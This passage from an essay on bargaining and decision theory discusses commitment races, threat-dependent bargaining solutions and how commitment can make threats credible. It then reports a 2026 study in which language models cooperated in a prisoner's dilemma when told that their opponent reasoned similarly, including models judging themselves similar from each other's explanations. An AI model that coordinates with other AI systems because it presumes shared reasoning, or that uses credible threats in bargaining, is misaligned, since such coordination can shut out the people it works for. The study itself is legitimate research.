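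Theorists call this a commitment race, though going first needn't mean acting earlier in time. Mira can go first by fixing her policy after less thought, before she has worked out what Tom will do.

Mira has less reason to race if her choice and Tom's are linked. Suppose Tom's choice matches Mira's with probability δ, and otherwise he yields half the time. Insisting is then worth 1.3(1 − δ) and yielding is worth 2δ + 1.1(1 − δ), so she should yield if δ is above about 9%. Even a weak link is enough here, but an agent who thinks that people with other values reason quite differently from her may doubt that there is even a weak link.

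One suggested defence is to refuse unfair terms often enough that the other agent expects to do worse by demanding them. If Tom accepts Mira's harsh terms only 75% of the time, she expects 1.95 from insisting, which is less than the 2 she could have had. This works only if she foresees his refusals and they agree about what is fair, but forests and libraries have no common unit for measuring an equal split. Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period, during which agents can see each other's commitments and withdraw their own. But agents might then compete over who makes the final decision.

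### Bargaining with less reward for threats

The Nash solution depends on what happens if there is no deal, so an agent can improve her share by making that outcome worse for the other side. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if both do what is best for themselves. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. But the second player has an option that would cut the first player's result to −3 and her own to 2. If she can credibly threaten to use it, the Nash solution moves to 2.5 for the first player and 4.75 for her, which leaves the first player worse off than if nobody had bargained. Treutlein proves that this outcome, too, can be a dependency equilibrium, though he doubts that threats should matter much between agents who can't communicate.

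In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor (2022) looks for a bargaining rule that rewards threats less. He starts from the CoCo value, a solution for players who can pay each other. The players earn as much as they can together, then divide it according to an imaginary contest in which each tries to maximise the gap between their own payoff and the other's. Under the CoCo value, a player who acquires a weapon that is harmless to them, but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it.

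Diffractor traces the problem to an axiom that gaining an extra option should never leave a player with less. In the game of chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If someone gives her a steering wheel, the opponent can ask her to take turns swerving. It might be reasonable to give way to someone who can't help being dangerous, even if we refuse to give way to someone who chooses to be.

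The proposed replacement requires the fallback to be a correlated equilibrium. The players may follow a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss that decides which driver swerves, and neither would gain by being the only one to deviate. They then split the surplus over that fallback equally. A threat that would hurt the person who carried it out no longer counts, because she would rather do something else if talks failed.

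Diffractor acknowledges that this leaves two problems. There are usually many correlated equilibria, some fairer than others, and there is no rule for choosing one. With more than two players, it is also unclear how much a coalition could get on its own, since that depends on whether the outsiders fight or join forces.

A commenter raises a more relevant objection: someone who dismisses a threat because nobody would want to carry it out after talks fail is reasoning like an agent who updates. An agent who follows UDT or FDT can adopt a policy of carrying out threats if that policy does better on average, just as she can adopt a policy of paying Omega. So the ability to keep commitments, which helps these agents cooperate, can also make their threats credible.

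### Telling language models how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI systems behave when told how similar another player's reasoning is to their own. Nine language models, most chosen partly for their low cost, played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 2 points each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a lone defector got 3 while the cooperator got nothing. In the prompt, the researchers gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how alike the two players' reasoning was on the same strategic problem. They also told it that both players were independently trying to maximise their *own* points. They collected ten answers for each setting.

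Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given similarity scores, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score.

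Kundu and colleagues compare this with a simple formal model. If one player switches from defecting to cooperating, the other also switches with probability b and otherwise keeps defecting. Cooperating then yields 2b, compared with 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%. When they raised the reward for cooperation so that this threshold fell to 20% or less, three of the five models they retested cooperated almost every time once scores reached 10% to 30%.

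In their written reasoning, the models mentioned their own points throughout but rarely the total for both players. At high scores, up to 96% of this reasoning included the argument that similar players will reach the same decision. This suggests that the models cooperated because they expected it to earn them more points, but it doesn't show that they were right to cooperate. A causal decision theorist would still defect at a score of 100%, and Kundu and colleagues say that their experiments are unlikely to settle who is correct.

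Some of the models' behaviour is hard to justify under any decision theory. When the prompt described the same scores as measures of difference, Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemma 4 cooperated only at 0% difference. Three models cooperated at least some of the time when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The researchers also told five models that the score came from a particular test, and two of the tests were die rolls and coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma treated those scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

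The researchers then measured real similarity between these five models, using 150 questions from each of four tests. The first score usually reflected how often two models gave the same answers. For the second, a model read its partner's answers and explanations and judged how similar they were to its own, without seeing its own answers. The models then played the game with these scores. In the table, an average of 1 point means everyone defected and 2 means everyone cooperated.

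| Source of the score | Average points, measured agreement | Average points, models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last row shows the largest gap. The models often disagreed about the exam questions, and they almost always defected when the scores were based on that disagreement. But when they read each other's explanations, they judged themselves to be similar anyway and mostly cooperated. Mira and Tom would make a similar mistake if each took the other's familiar style of argument as proof that they would reach the same decision.
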